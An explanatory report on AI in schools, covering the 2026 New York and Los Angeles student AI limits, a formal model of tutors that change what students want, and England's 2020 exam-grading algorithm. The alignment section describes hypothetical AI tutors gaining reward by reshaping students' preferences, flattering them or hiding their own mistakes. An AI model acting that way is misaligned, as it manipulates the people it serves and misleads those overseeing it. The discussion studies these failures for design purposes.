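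On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States both announced limits on students' use of AI.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The mayor and the schools chancellor announced the policy | Senior administrators, on their own authority |
| Grades | Up to grade 8 | All |
| What it stops | Student use of generative AI tools, including chatbots and AI tutors | Student use of generative AI on district devices |
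| How long | The 2026–27 school year | The school year, while officials write a policy |
| What remains | Exceptions for some pupils with special needs and English learners; limited high school pilots | Lessons about AI |

New York's moratorium affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the total, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New York City is putting the brakes on AI*. Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in five pilots with time limits, such as 20 minutes a week for a maths tutor. The city also banned companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, in every grade. Teachers may plan lessons with AI but may not use it to grade work. Days before term began, it was unclear which tools the policy covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

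Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that parent groups had campaigned for a moratorium and that more than half of the City Council had signed a letter against expanding AI in classrooms. Michael Mulgrew, the president of the teachers' union, said that parents were "getting very, very upset" about AI. This shows that many people cared strongly, but it doesn't show how the average parent's view had changed. A campaign can grow because more parents object, or because those who always objected have organised.

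The people in charge had also changed. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks soon after its release in late 2022, then reversed course and set up an AI policy office. The city's March 2026 guidance set no limits by grade. Education Week's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026) reports that the city then tightened its rules again under a new mayor and chancellor. Three policies in four years are therefore weak evidence that parents changed their minds three times. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education non-profit Digital Promise, called the latest policy a "knee-jerk reaction" and warned that poorer pupils would lose most, because better-off families can teach their children about AI at home.

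*LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Los Angeles administrators introduced a block on student AI use in the spirit of the school board's unanimous June vote to limit screen time. The block surprised school board members. Kelly Gonez thought the previous year's policy still applied, under which older students could use AI after lessons on digital responsibility. Nick Melvoin was uncomfortable that the board had not authorised the block. Neither objected to the block itself. Parents in the group Schools Beyond Screens came to the meeting to ask for a moratorium and learned there that one was already in place.

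The June vote is indirect evidence at best, since someone can want less screen time and still accept a supervised AI lesson. The day before the block became public, *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026) told readers how they could help decide the district's approach. Any preferences the district collected after that could inform its permanent policy but not the decision to impose the block. By October, experts and students had mixed reactions, according to *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (LAist, 2026).

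RAND's figures give both districts some support, because they show that students themselves had grown more worried about critical thinking. But the figures are national, stop in December 2025, and don't show whether students want a ban. Neither the campaigns nor the June vote shows how the same local parents would have answered the same question a year apart.

The limits will also affect later data. In November, the Los Angeles school district used another company's filter to block the AI summaries in Google's search results on student devices, after Google said it would not let schools switch them off (Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD blocks Google AI* (2026)). If records from school laptops show less AI use this year, the filter is the obvious reason, and we won't be able to tell from the records whether students want AI less.

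New York plans to spend the year studying AI's effects, and could measure preferences properly during that time by asking the same parents the same question in autumn and again in summer. Repeating the question within each survey would let it estimate error. Because the moratorium covers pupils only up to grade 8, New York could also compare their parents with parents of high school students. If both groups' views changed by the same amount, news about AI would be a more likely cause than experience of the moratorium.

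## Deciding which preferences to serve when they change

Once a district has established that its pupils really changed their minds, it still has to decide which of their preferences should count. This is unusually hard in education, because changing what people want is part of its purpose. A teacher whose pupil hates poetry at 12 and loves it at 16 has probably done her job well, and an AI tutor that served only the 12-year-old's wishes would never have assigned a poem. But a tutor rewarded for satisfying the 16-year-old's wishes could skip poetry and more easily give the pupil a taste for something simpler, such as constant praise, and then supply it.

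### A model in which the reward can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically as a dynamic reward Markov decision process. A standard learning system has one fixed reward function, but this model has a separate one for each of the person's cognitive states. A cognitive state includes anything in her mind that affects how she judges an action, such as her preferences, beliefs or mood. The system's actions can move her from one state to another.

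A person can also have preferences about how to handle times when her preferences will be different. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to order fast food. Similarly, a student might ask a tutor on Sunday not to give her any answers that week, and then demand one at midnight on Thursday.

The model includes both of her reward functions but doesn't specify which one the tutor should follow. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns the highest possible total reward under every reward function the person could come to have. Somebody then has to decide which reward function counts before any policy can be called best.

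### A tutor that gives answers or hints

Suppose a tutor can respond to each question with an answer or a hint. The student starts out preferring answers. A single hint makes her prefer hints, and a single answer makes her prefer answers again.

| The student's view | Value of an answer | Value of a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers answers (at the start) | +1 | −1 |
| Prefers hints | −1 | +2 |

This case is normatively ambiguous because the tutor should always give answers under the first view and always give hints under the second.

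A designer might score each step by the view the student holds when she asks. Over two steps, answers score 1 + 1 = 2 and hints score −1 + 2 = 1, so the tutor gives answers. Over four steps, answers score 4 and hints score −1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 5, so it gives hints. The first hint scores less than an answer, so hints come out ahead only if the tutor plans for enough steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for changes that can't be reversed. They show that if a person's average reward would be higher after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring it about. So by choosing how many steps the tutor plans for, a designer may also be choosing what the student will come to want.

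If the designer scores every step by the student's initial view, answers score higher than hints however long the session lasts. Over four steps, answers total 4 and hints total −4.

The first method also depends on comparing numbers between the two views. If the student who prefers hints valued them at +1 and answers at −0.5, she would still prefer hints, but four hints would score only 2 and she would get answers. Her choices can't show which scale is right, just as the teachers' choices couldn't when the district halved their utilities. The student would also have a reason to exaggerate under each view. If she rates hints at −3 at the start, four hints score 3 and she gets answers. If she later rates them at +3, they score 6 and she gets hints. Carroll and colleagues point out that the exaggeration would never end, because she could always respond with a larger number under the other view.

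### The same numbers with a different story

Many teachers would be pleased if a student came to prefer hints. Suppose instead that a student likes writing her own essays. She values writing a paragraph herself at +1 and having the tutor write it at −1. After the tutor writes one paragraph, she values having it write the next at +2 and writing it herself at −1. Writing a paragraph herself restores her original preferences.

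The table of values is the same, with "left to write" in place of "answer" and "tutor writes" in place of "hint". If each step is scored by her view at that step, writing her essay for her wins by 5 to 4 over four steps. Most teachers would call this dependence, but nothing in the model distinguishes it from the first story.

Carroll and colleagues make the same argument with two other cases. In one, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he will then want more conspiracy theories. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to get off the sofa, and she will then want to be nudged. The states, actions and rewards are identical in both cases, so any general scoring rule has to treat Bob and Diana alike.

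One reply is that the model leaves out relevant facts. A designer could add how well each student works without the tutor, which would probably rise in the first story and fall in the second. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on such omissions, but they doubt that anyone could include every morally relevant fact. Somebody would also have to decide that working without the tutor matters, since by the end the second student doesn't think so.

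### Eight notions of what the tutor should aim for

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each a way of choosing which view counts. Some require a baseline, meaning what would happen without the system. In the table, the baseline is that the student without a tutor would look up the answers and go on preferring them.

| Notion | Which view counts | Tutor's choice over four steps | Main weakness |
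|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her view at each step | Hints (5 to 4) | Rewards the tutor for changing her view if the new one earns more |
| Final reward | Her view at the end | Hints (8 to 4) | Gives no weight to what she wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Her view at the start | Answers (4 to −4) | Can lock her into that view |
| Natural shifts reward | The view she would have had at each step without the tutor | Answers | Can't help her improve on how she would have developed anyway |
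| Constrained real-time reward | Her view at each step, but the tutor may not change how her views develop | Answers | Can rule out almost everything useful |
| Myopic reward | Her present view, one step at a time | Answers | Misses later benefits and later harm |
| Privileged reward | One view that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the view picked | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every view she could come to hold; none may do worse than without the tutor | Answers | Often permits only the baseline |

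Under five of the eight notions, the system gives the first student answers. Under the same five, it leaves the student in the essay story to write for herself, which looks like the right result. A designer who adopted one of these five to prevent dependence would also prevent the first student from learning to like hints.

Final reward resembles the usual way of training language models on people's ratings of finished replies. It has some appeal for schools, because students may understand a course better once they have taken it. But a tutor can improve its final score by flattering the student or hiding its own mistakes. In the example, final reward favours hints even when there is only one step, because getting the hint makes the student approve of it.

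Initial reward looks safer because the tutor gains nothing from a change in the student's view as such, but it can entrench the view she started with. If a teacher used a lesson to get her to like hints, the tutor would go back to giving answers, and she would soon prefer them again. Asking her each term what she wants might not help, because by then she would say "answers". Initial reward can also change people in ways that make them unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life. A system that follows his initial view pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now scores every step −10.

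Using a myopic reward, so that the system plans only one step ahead, doesn't solve the problem either. A news recommender built this way would choose clickbait every time, because readers lose trust only later. An AI tutor could make the same mistake by choosing games that amuse students today but bore them within days.

ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable) lets a system influence people if the result is at least as good as the baseline according to every view they could come to hold. Carroll and colleagues developed it partly because beneficial influence may be the whole point of an educational assistant. In the tutor example, however, a single hint makes the student worse off according to her initial view, so the tutor may give only answers. If the baseline were a human teacher who always gives hints, the tutor could give only hints, because a single answer would make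 the student worse off according to her second view. What the tutor may do therefore depends on the baseline, and ParetoUD can't help a school choose one.

The paper's examples are small and invented, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often a real tutor would fail. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose wishes count.

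### Limits on how far a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond that a system can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should limit how it does so. They propose five conditions, which would apply to a tutor roughly as follows:

- **Inner coherence:** the tutor doesn't set a student's short-term wants against her longer-term goals and values.
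- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, she doesn't wish it had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences don't move too far from where they would have been under a chosen baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the tutor doesn't add to the factual errors that shape her preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the tutor is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

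Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the student who now relies on the tutor for her essays may be content with that. Bounded influence is meant to catch such cases. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor. Suppose 10%, 20% and 30% of a human tutor's students prefer hints after one, two and three weeks, compared with 15%, 35% and 55% of an AI tutor's students. The gaps are 5, 15 and 25 percentage points, which add up to 45. If a school limits the total to 50 and each gap to 20, the AI tutor fails in the third week because that week's gap is 25.

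A school could calculate this limit, but it treats good and bad changes alike. An AI tutor that made far more students love maths than a human tutor does would fail it. The formula also compares average preferences, so a tutor that made half its students much more dependent and the other half much less dependent could show no gap.

Epistemic integrity is easier to defend, because correcting a factual error is an ordinary part of teaching. Kanwal and Tran found in earlier research that students' preferences about education can rest on inaccurate folk theories, and that the preferences change when those theories are corrected. The Harvard physics students who mistook effort for poor learning are a likely example. But not every change comes from better information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes learning from genuine value change, which leaves a person's preferences no better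 informed than before. A pupil who comes to love poetry has learned some facts about it, but those facts are probably not the main reason she loves it.

Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the thresholds and the measurement method open. They acknowledge that someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements.

Other researchers have focused on tracking people's preferences as they change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system which learns only from past preferences gives no weight to a person's future selves, and suggests quickly updating the system's model of the person as a partial remedy. Current systems may struggle to do this. According to *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants over long periods, models can remember what a user said without knowing what she prefers now. Even perfect updating wouldn't help the student in the tutor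 example, because a tutor that follows her current preference for answers never gives her the hint that would change her mind.

A reward can also depend on the order of events. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) describes reward machines, which can, for instance, reward dessert only if it follows the main course. A designer could use one to reward a tutor for showing a solution only after the student has made an attempt, or to hold the tutor to what she asked for on Sunday. Reward machines make a chosen rule easier to write down, but that was not the main obstacle, since Carroll and colleagues prove that any of their notions can become an ordinary fixed reward once the system keeps a full record of what has happened.

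Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow only legitimate changes in preference. The harder task is to tell these from illegitimate ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models can disempower their users, offers working criteria: a change is genuine moral learning if the user has reflected on the AI's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically hers. A teacher could check for reflection by asking a student why she changed her mind. The feeling of authenticity is weaker evidence, since successful manipulation could produce it too.

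Philosophers were working on this problem before AI tutors existed, and four of their answers can be turned into rules for a school.

### Helping students who want to change

Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* is about people who try to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. A student may take a music class because she suspects there is more in classical music than she can hear. According to the publisher's description on Goodreads, such people act on "proleptic" reasons, which they know are defective versions of the reasons they expect to grasp later. In a review of the book, also titled *Aspiration*, Thomason explains that Callard sees this process as gradual and uneven. People who become parents, for instance, have usually spent time imagining parenthood and watching other people's children.

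A tutor following this idea would ask students at the start what they hope to come to value, and would count a later change of preference in its favour only if the change goes in that direction. This rule separates the two stories, because many students would like to do maths on their own and hardly any hope to become unable to write without AI. It also gives a tutor a reason to refuse some requests, because aspirants know that their grasp of the value is incomplete. In a passage quoted in DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*, Callard calls them "characteristically needy people" who require teachers and other helpers.

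But schools also have to teach pupils who don't aspire to anything of the kind. A 12-year-old who is in an algebra lesson because the law requires it doesn't hope to love algebra, so a tutor can't serve that hope. Even with willing students, it may be hard to tell what they want. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review, objects that Callard's aspirants have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire to do it. A student who tells a tutor that she wants to appreciate music may feel that respect, or may just be giving the answer she thinks her teacher wants.

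### Asking students whether they want to find out

L. A. Paul writes about experiences that people can't evaluate in advance. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes her definitions of two kinds. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it. A personally transformative one changes her point of view enough to revise her core preferences. Paul's best-known example is becoming a vampire. Paul (2019) explains that you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, so you can't compare it with your present life beforehand, and the testimony of contented vampires may not be good evidence.

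According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, her advice to someone deciding whether to become a doctor is to ask whether she wants to discover what being a doctor is like. A school could ask a 16-year-old who is considering a boarding school for musicians whether she wants to discover what studying there is like, instead of asking her to predict how happy she'll be. The question is less useful for small changes, because a student who wonders whether she would like hints can try one.

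Curiosity is a poor guide to which changes are good, however. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul's remark that even choices which bring hardship "are not without revelation". If so, almost any new experience could pass the test. A student may be equally curious about life at the music school and about letting an AI write all her essays, and the rule gives her no reason to prefer the first. The rule works better as a form of consent, because a school that asks the question honestly has told her that she may come out wanting different things.

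### Weighing earlier and later selves

Richard Pettigrew's answer covers more cases because it produces a number. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes how, after a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, he came to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, which makes the choice resemble a group decision. According to a University of Bristol page on the project, he combines the selves' utilities in a weighted average, and most of the work is in setting the weights.

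In a simplified version of this for the tutor example, the student who prefers hints has weight w and the student who prefers answers has weight 1 − w. Each answer is then worth (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w, and each hint is worth −(1 − w) + 2w = 3w − 1. Hints are worth more if w is above 0.4, however many steps there are. A designer can publish that figure and let people debate it, which is better than leaving the choice hidden in the length of a training session.

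But the figure is also 0.4 in the essay story. If a company gives both views equal weight, its tutor will give hints to the first student and write essays for the second. To treat the two differently, the weights would have to depend on how the change happened or what it did to the student. Pettigrew does allow history to matter. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he argues that when a past self has made a sacrifice that benefits the present one, we may, and sometimes must, give weight to the past self's values. If a student gave up two years of weekends to get into a demanding physics course and now wants to drop it, her earlier wish should perhaps count for something.

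It is also unclear which selves to include. If the tutor only ever gives answers, the student who likes hints will never exist, and it isn't obvious why her view should have any weight. If the tutor does give hints, it creates one of the selves whose preferences are being counted. Pettigrew discusses a similar worry that Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about nudges. A common test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards, but they may approve only because it changed their values. Pettigrew looks for a better test in his weighted averages, but the result again depends mostly on the weights. Nobody has a way to measure these for a 12-year-old, and a company could choose whatever weights made its product look good.

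### Keeping a child's options open

Unlike the other three principles, Joel Feinberg's is specifically about children. *The child's right to an open future* (Darby, 2013) explains his view that children have "rights in trust", which they can't exercise until they grow up, and that adults should not close off those choices in the meantime.

The standard test case is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, describes the effect on a 15-year-old who was denied the right to decide on her own education. Many of the Amish children would probably have endorsed the Amish way of life as adults, but Ebels-Duggan points out in *Featured Philosop-her* that this can't be enough to make a future open, because the parents aim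 to produce adults who endorse Amish values. Feinberg objects that the children lack access to other options.

This principle handles the two stories better than the other three because it relies on what students can do rather than what they approve of. A student who has learned to work from hints can still ask for an answer, but one who can no longer write a paragraph has lost an option, even if she doesn't miss it. A school can test for this kind of loss by setting work that students have to do without the tutor.

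The principle is much less helpful in choosing between options. Every hour of violin is an hour without football, and a child brought up outside an Amish community loses the chance to grow up inside one. Nobody can keep everything open, and counting options would give a choice between ten brands of tutoring software more weight than the ability to read. Millum goes further in *No right to an open future*, arguing that there is no compelling case for a distinctive right of this kind. He thinks the justified claims made in its name follow from the child's interests or from other rights that nobody disputes. If he is right, a school can still protect reading and arithmetic, but it has to explain why these are in a child's interests rather than just call them "options".

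### A limit for children and a choice for adults

Because each of these rules has weaknesses, a school may do better to use more than one. It could treat the open future as a limit and students' own aspirations as part of the objective. The limit would be that students must stay able to do the core work of the course without the tutor. GPT Base, which lowered exam scores in Turkey, would break this limit even if every student liked it. Among the tutors that meet the limit, the school could prefer the one that best helps students work towards what they said they wanted to become.

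A 12-year-old should not be able to turn the limit off, because she has had little chance to find out what she would be giving up. A university could let a nurse who studies part-time turn it off for work that doesn't count towards a professional qualification.

This arrangement still gives a tutor no reason to set poetry for a pupil who hates it, because she can read a poem without help, which rules out the limit as a reason, and she doesn't aspire to enjoy one. If she should read poetry anyway, the reason has to come from a curriculum, which in a state school is a public decision that parents and teachers can see and dispute. A supplier that rewarded a tutor for making pupils love poetry, or anything else, would be making the same decision without telling them.

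## Testing an objective before use and revising it afterwards

A district can consult widely, choose sensible measures and weights, and still produce decisions that families reject, as Boston did. Five tests can reveal the problem earlier. The table starts with the test that takes the least work, so that if one fails, the district can repair the objective before running the more demanding ones.

### Five tests before use

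| Test | What failure looks like | Who should see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict held-back answers | The objective barely beats guessing, or does much worse for one group | The designer, and somebody who did not build the system |
| Show people decisions | People who supported the aims refuse the decisions | The people affected, and the board before it votes |
| List who loses most | Nobody can give the person at the top of the list a good reason | Those people or whoever speaks for them, and the board |
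| Look at extreme solutions | The best-scoring plan is plainly absurd | Teachers, drivers and others who know how a school day works |
| Run the system beside the existing process | Where the two disagree, staff usually prefer the old decision | The staff who will use it, and an outside reviewer |

For the first test, the designer sets aside the answers of one parent in five before she estimates any weights. She then checks how often the finished objective picks the option those parents picked. Suppose they chose the later start in 58% of the comparisons. Always guessing "later" would be right 58% of the time, so an objective that scores 60% is barely better than that guess. If parents contradict themselves 12% of the time when they answer the same question twice, about 6% of single answers are slips, and even a perfect objective would match only about 94%. The designer should also calculate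 the score for each group, because an objective that scores 85% overall may score only 60% among families without a car.

Many designers test only for accuracy. McConvey and colleagues found ten earlier reviews of algorithms in higher education, and only one of them analyzed any ethical issues.

For the second test, the district shows each parent what a draft would mean for their child, such as the start time, the length of the bus ride and when the child would get home. It asks whether the parent would accept this and, if not, what would have to change. The sample should include some parents chosen at random and some whose children would do badly under the draft. The district can go ahead despite some refusals, since almost every plan makes somebody worse off. But if 80% of parents support the aims and only 45% accept the result, the weights are probably wrong or a measure is missing.

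The third test is meant to find people whose losses don't show up in an average. If a new timetable saves 1,000 pupils five minutes a day but makes 20 others lose 90 minutes each, the average is still a gain of about three minutes. The designer should sort pupils by how much they lose and read the 50 worst cases individually. She may find that the 20 pupils all attend the same special school, which none of the measures in the objective covers.

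She looks for extreme solutions by removing the limits one at a time, giving a single measure nearly all the weight, and running the solver. If the cheapest timetable has six-year-olds waiting for a bus at 5:45, one of the limits was making up for a measure missing from the objective. To test a learned model, she invents cases instead, such as a brilliant pupil in a school with poor past results.

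In the last test, the old process keeps making the decisions for a term or a year while the new system records what it would have decided. Staff then judge the cases where the two differ, without knowing which process made which decision. Agreement between the two proves little if the old process was unfair, and nobody learns how families would have reacted to the new system's decisions, because those never took effect.

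### How England graded students without exams

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. These were GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18 and which universities use to select students. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to find another way to award the grades. Its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), lists five aims:

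- give students the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams
- treat as many students as possible by a common method
- protect students from systematic advantage or disadvantage
- choose a method that exam boards could deliver on time and check
- make the method transparent and easy to explain where possible.

Ofqual put these aims to public consultation, and 89% of respondents agreed with them. Fewer supported specific choices: only 54% agreed that statistics should count for more than teachers' grades, and 45% agreed that the model should ignore whether a school's results were rising or falling, with 29% neutral. According to a statement by the education department, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), only 45% of teachers' unions and representative groups supported the aims.

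Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual wanted rankings because people compare students with each other more reliably than they predict grades. The model then worked as follows, in outline:

1. It took the school's grades in that subject over recent years, usually three for A levels.
2. It adjusted them if this year's students had better or worse earlier results than previous students.
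3. It gave out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose 20% of a school's chemistry students had earned an A or better in the past, and the GCSE results of this year's 20 students raised the share for their class to 25%. The top five in the ranking would get at least an A. If the teachers had proposed an A or better for nine students, those ranked sixth to ninth would get a B or lower. The only things about those four students that would count are their rank and their small effect on the class's average.

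The model gave more weight to teachers' grades if a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting the current and earlier years together. Teachers' grades tended to be generous. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. If Ofqual had accepted every teacher's grade, the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year.

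### What Ofqual tested, and what happened in August

Ofqual and the exam boards compared 11 models by using each to predict 2019 grades from earlier years' data. The one they chose was among the most accurate. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students at schools with at least ten entries in the subject. It did so in only 12 of 22 GCSE subjects.

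This was a serious test, but easier than the real task. No teachers' rankings existed for 2019, so Ofqual ranked students by the marks they had earned in the exams. In 2020 the model had to rely on teachers' judgement, which tracks exam results well but not perfectly. "Within one grade" was also a generous standard, because a single grade can decide whether a student gets into university.

Ofqual also checked whether predictions were less accurate for schools with more girls, more poor pupils or more pupils from ethnic minorities, and found very small effects. Before results day, it searched for students whose grades the model might get wrong, such as exceptionally able students in schools with average intakes. According to *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, one method flagged 0.4% of entries and another 0.3%. Ofqual concluded that it could not tell which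 of these grades were wrong, and left the matter to appeals.

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. According to figures widely reported that day, the model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, or roughly 280,000 of 718,000 entries. Ofqual's interim report emphasises a more favourable figure, that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. Both figures can be true because most of the lowered grades fell by exactly one grade.

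The students with the clearest grievance were those who might have done better than their school's past results suggested. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, accepted in a UK Parliament hearing that the exception for small classes gave private schools an advantage. Large sixth-form colleges, which educate many poorer students, rarely qualified for it.

On 17 August, four days after the results, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades, according to a notice on the *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Students got the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Ofqual later apologised for the distress.

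### Which test would have exposed the problem

Showing people individual decisions would probably have revealed the problem soonest. Ofqual could have asked parents in May about an invented student: "Her teachers expect an A. Few students at her school have ever earned one, so she gets a B. Would you accept this?" The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that, where the regulators of the UK's four nations had tested acceptability, they focused on how grades were calculated and not on how this affected individuals. The people who answered the consultation had agreed to aims and principles without seeing how these would affect any individual student.

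Working through a hypothetical extreme case on paper would have shown the same flaw. In a school where nobody has earned an A* in chemistry in three years, one outstanding student joins a class of 20. Her GCSE results suggest a 40% chance of an A*, compared with 2% for a typical student there. She raises the class's expected share of A* grades by (40 − 2) ÷ 20 = 1.9 percentage points, or about 0.4 of a student. This rounds to zero, so she can't get an A* even if her teachers rank her first.

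Once the teachers' grades arrived in early June, Ofqual could have listed the students who stood to lose the most. About 3.6% of final grades differed from the teacher's by two grades or more, which would be about 26,000 A-level entries. A small team could have read 200 of them in a few days. Ofqual did search for unreliable grades, but it could not establish whether any of those it flagged were wrong. But many students objected to losing a grade because of other people's results when they had never sat the exam, and that objection applied to accurate grades too.

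The two remaining tests would have helped less. Ofqual did run one of them, checking the model's predictions against held-back results, and the model did reasonably well. The other, running the model alongside the existing process, was impossible because the exams had been cancelled.

Someone also had to be able to act on the problem once it was found. According to EdCentral, a committee of MPs recommended in early July that Ofqual publish the model immediately so that others could examine it, and Ofqual refused. Jon Coles, a former senior education official, told the Covid inquiry that he had warned the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, of "serious unfairness" before the results. Tes reports that, according to Coles, Williamson replied that it was probably too late to do anything, though Williamson does not recall saying this. A district should therefore decide before testing who can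 stop the launch, what result would stop it, and what will happen instead.

### The regulator's defence and the later assessment

Ofqual argued that accepting every teacher's grade would have been less fair, because some schools had graded generously and others strictly, and students at the generous schools would have gained an advantage. Taylor told MPs that standardised results were better for poorer students than unstandardised ones and reduced private schools' advantage overall, despite the problem with small classes. He also said that the process was "not biased" and had not widened the gap between groups (Research Live, *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair*). Ofqual had first advised the government to hold exams with social distancing.

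Much of this defence is sound. Teachers' grades were inflated, and nobody has shown that the model widened gaps between groups. But the defence concerns averages, and a student who has lost a university place doesn't benefit from those gaps staying the same. Two of Ofqual's aims, common treatment and protection from systematic disadvantage, were also hard to reconcile with an exception that favoured small classes.

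All four UK nations used statistical models and then withdrew the grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which reviewed the episode at the Royal Statistical Society's request, concluded that the regulators had acted with integrity and that any model would have struggled to win public confidence. But it criticised them for relying too much on a model's ability to predict individual grades, explaining its limits too little, and reviewing too few individual results before they came out. Williamson has since called the algorithm "quite clearly wrong", according to Education Business' *Williamson says many mistakes made over school closures*.

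Ofqual (2025) acknowledges in its evidence to the Covid inquiry that maintaining standards can produce results the public finds unpalatable. It sees its role in such cases as explaining the results and why standards matter. That may work for an exam system people have known for decades, but in 2020 the explanation came on the day students learned their grades, too late to change anything.

### What to watch once a system is in use

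Testing before use can't reveal every problem, so a school has to keep monitoring the system afterwards. Each of the usual signals is biased, mostly because some people are more able or willing to send it than others.

| Signal | Why it misleads | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Confident families appeal more, and the rules decide what counts | Review some cases where nobody appealed |
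| Staff overrides | Busy staff accept a bad recommendation, or override it for the loudest parent | Ask staff to decide some cases before seeing the recommendation |
| Opt-outs | Only people with an alternative can leave | Ask those who stayed whether they would leave if they could |
| Complaints by group | Some groups expect no answer, or can't complain in their own language | Phone a random sample from every group |
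| Fresh answers to the original questions | Unhappy people may reply more, and others get used to what they have | Use the same wording, and follow the same people |

Appeals may not reveal the problem a designer is looking for if the grounds for appeal are too narrow. The appeals planned in England in 2020 would have considered only whether the exam board had used the right data and applied the process correctly, so a student who thought the process itself was unfair would have had no grounds for appeal. The number of appeals or grade changes can also rise for reasons unrelated to fairness. Whittaker's *52% rise in GCSE grade changes* reports that the number of GCSE grades changed after review rose by half in one year before the pandemic, and that Ofqual's head blamed exam boards that "didn't follow rules".

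A group that complains more can have fewer problems. Suppose a district receives 30 complaints from 1,000 families in one neighbourhood and 10 from 1,000 families in another. If the first group reports half of its problems and the second only a tenth, the first has had 60 problems and the second 100. A district that used the raw counts to decide where to help would choose the first neighbourhood.

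A random check avoids this because nobody has to come forward. Ofqual already uses one for exam standards. Each year, just over 300 schools test 30 pupils in English and another 30 in maths. No pupil or school receives a result, so they have little reason to prepare, and Ofqual can see whether performance has really changed. A district could similarly choose 100 of its system's decisions at random each term and ask the families and staff concerned what happened.

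### When to reopen an objective

The district should write its rules for reopening the objective before it starts using the system. Otherwise, whoever is unhappy with the latest decision will want to reopen it, and whoever benefits will not. A workable set might be:

- **A date:** a full review every three years, even if nobody has complained.
- **A threshold:** an early review if acceptance in the repeated survey falls by ten points, or if one group's rate of upheld appeals is twice the average for two terms running.
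- **A change of law:** an immediate review of any limit or measure the new law affects.

Thresholds produce false alarms. If a district watches five independent signals and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by luck in a given year, there is a 23% chance that at least one will. A crossed threshold should therefore lead to an investigation first. Similarly, Ofqual requires an exam board to supply extra evidence that its standards have held only when its results differ from the statistical prediction by more than a certain amount, which depends partly on the number of entries.

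Average effects should not be the only trigger either. Schools Week's *Pearson rebuked over A-level maths paper failures* reports that Ofqual publicly rebuked an exam board in 2026 for its handling of maths papers that more than 75,000 students had sat. Ofqual accepted that any effect on results was too small to be statistically significant, so a threshold on average results would have missed the case. It still judged the failures serious because they were avoidable and had caused students anxiety.

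Reopening an objective also has to be separate from suspending the system. If an AI tutor starts giving pupils dangerous advice, a head teacher should be able to switch it off that afternoon, but not to change the weights in its objective, because other people agreed to them.

### Who may change it, and what to write down

Whoever answers to the people affected should have the authority to change a weight. In a school district, this is normally the elected board, after consultation. Engineers can change how the solver searches, but should have to report any change that alters decisions. No local body can relax a limit set by law. Ofqual must consult "such persons as it considers appropriate" before it revises its rules for exam boards, so it chooses whom to ask. A district could adopt a stricter rule by naming in advance the groups it must consult.

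In 2020 the responsibility was divided. The education secretary directed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years as far as possible, and Ofqual designed a model to do so. The Office for Statistics Regulation recommends making clear who commissions a model and who develops it. A written record for each weight and limit would help with this. For the direction on grades, it might have looked like this, with an invented last row:

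| Entry | The limit on overall grades in 2020 |
|---|---|
| What it requires | A distribution of grades similar to previous years |
| Reason | Universities and employers can compare students from different years |
| Evidence | Teachers' estimates tend to be too high |
| Who decided, and when | The education secretary, 31 March 2020 |
| Who bears the cost | Students who would have done better than their school's record |
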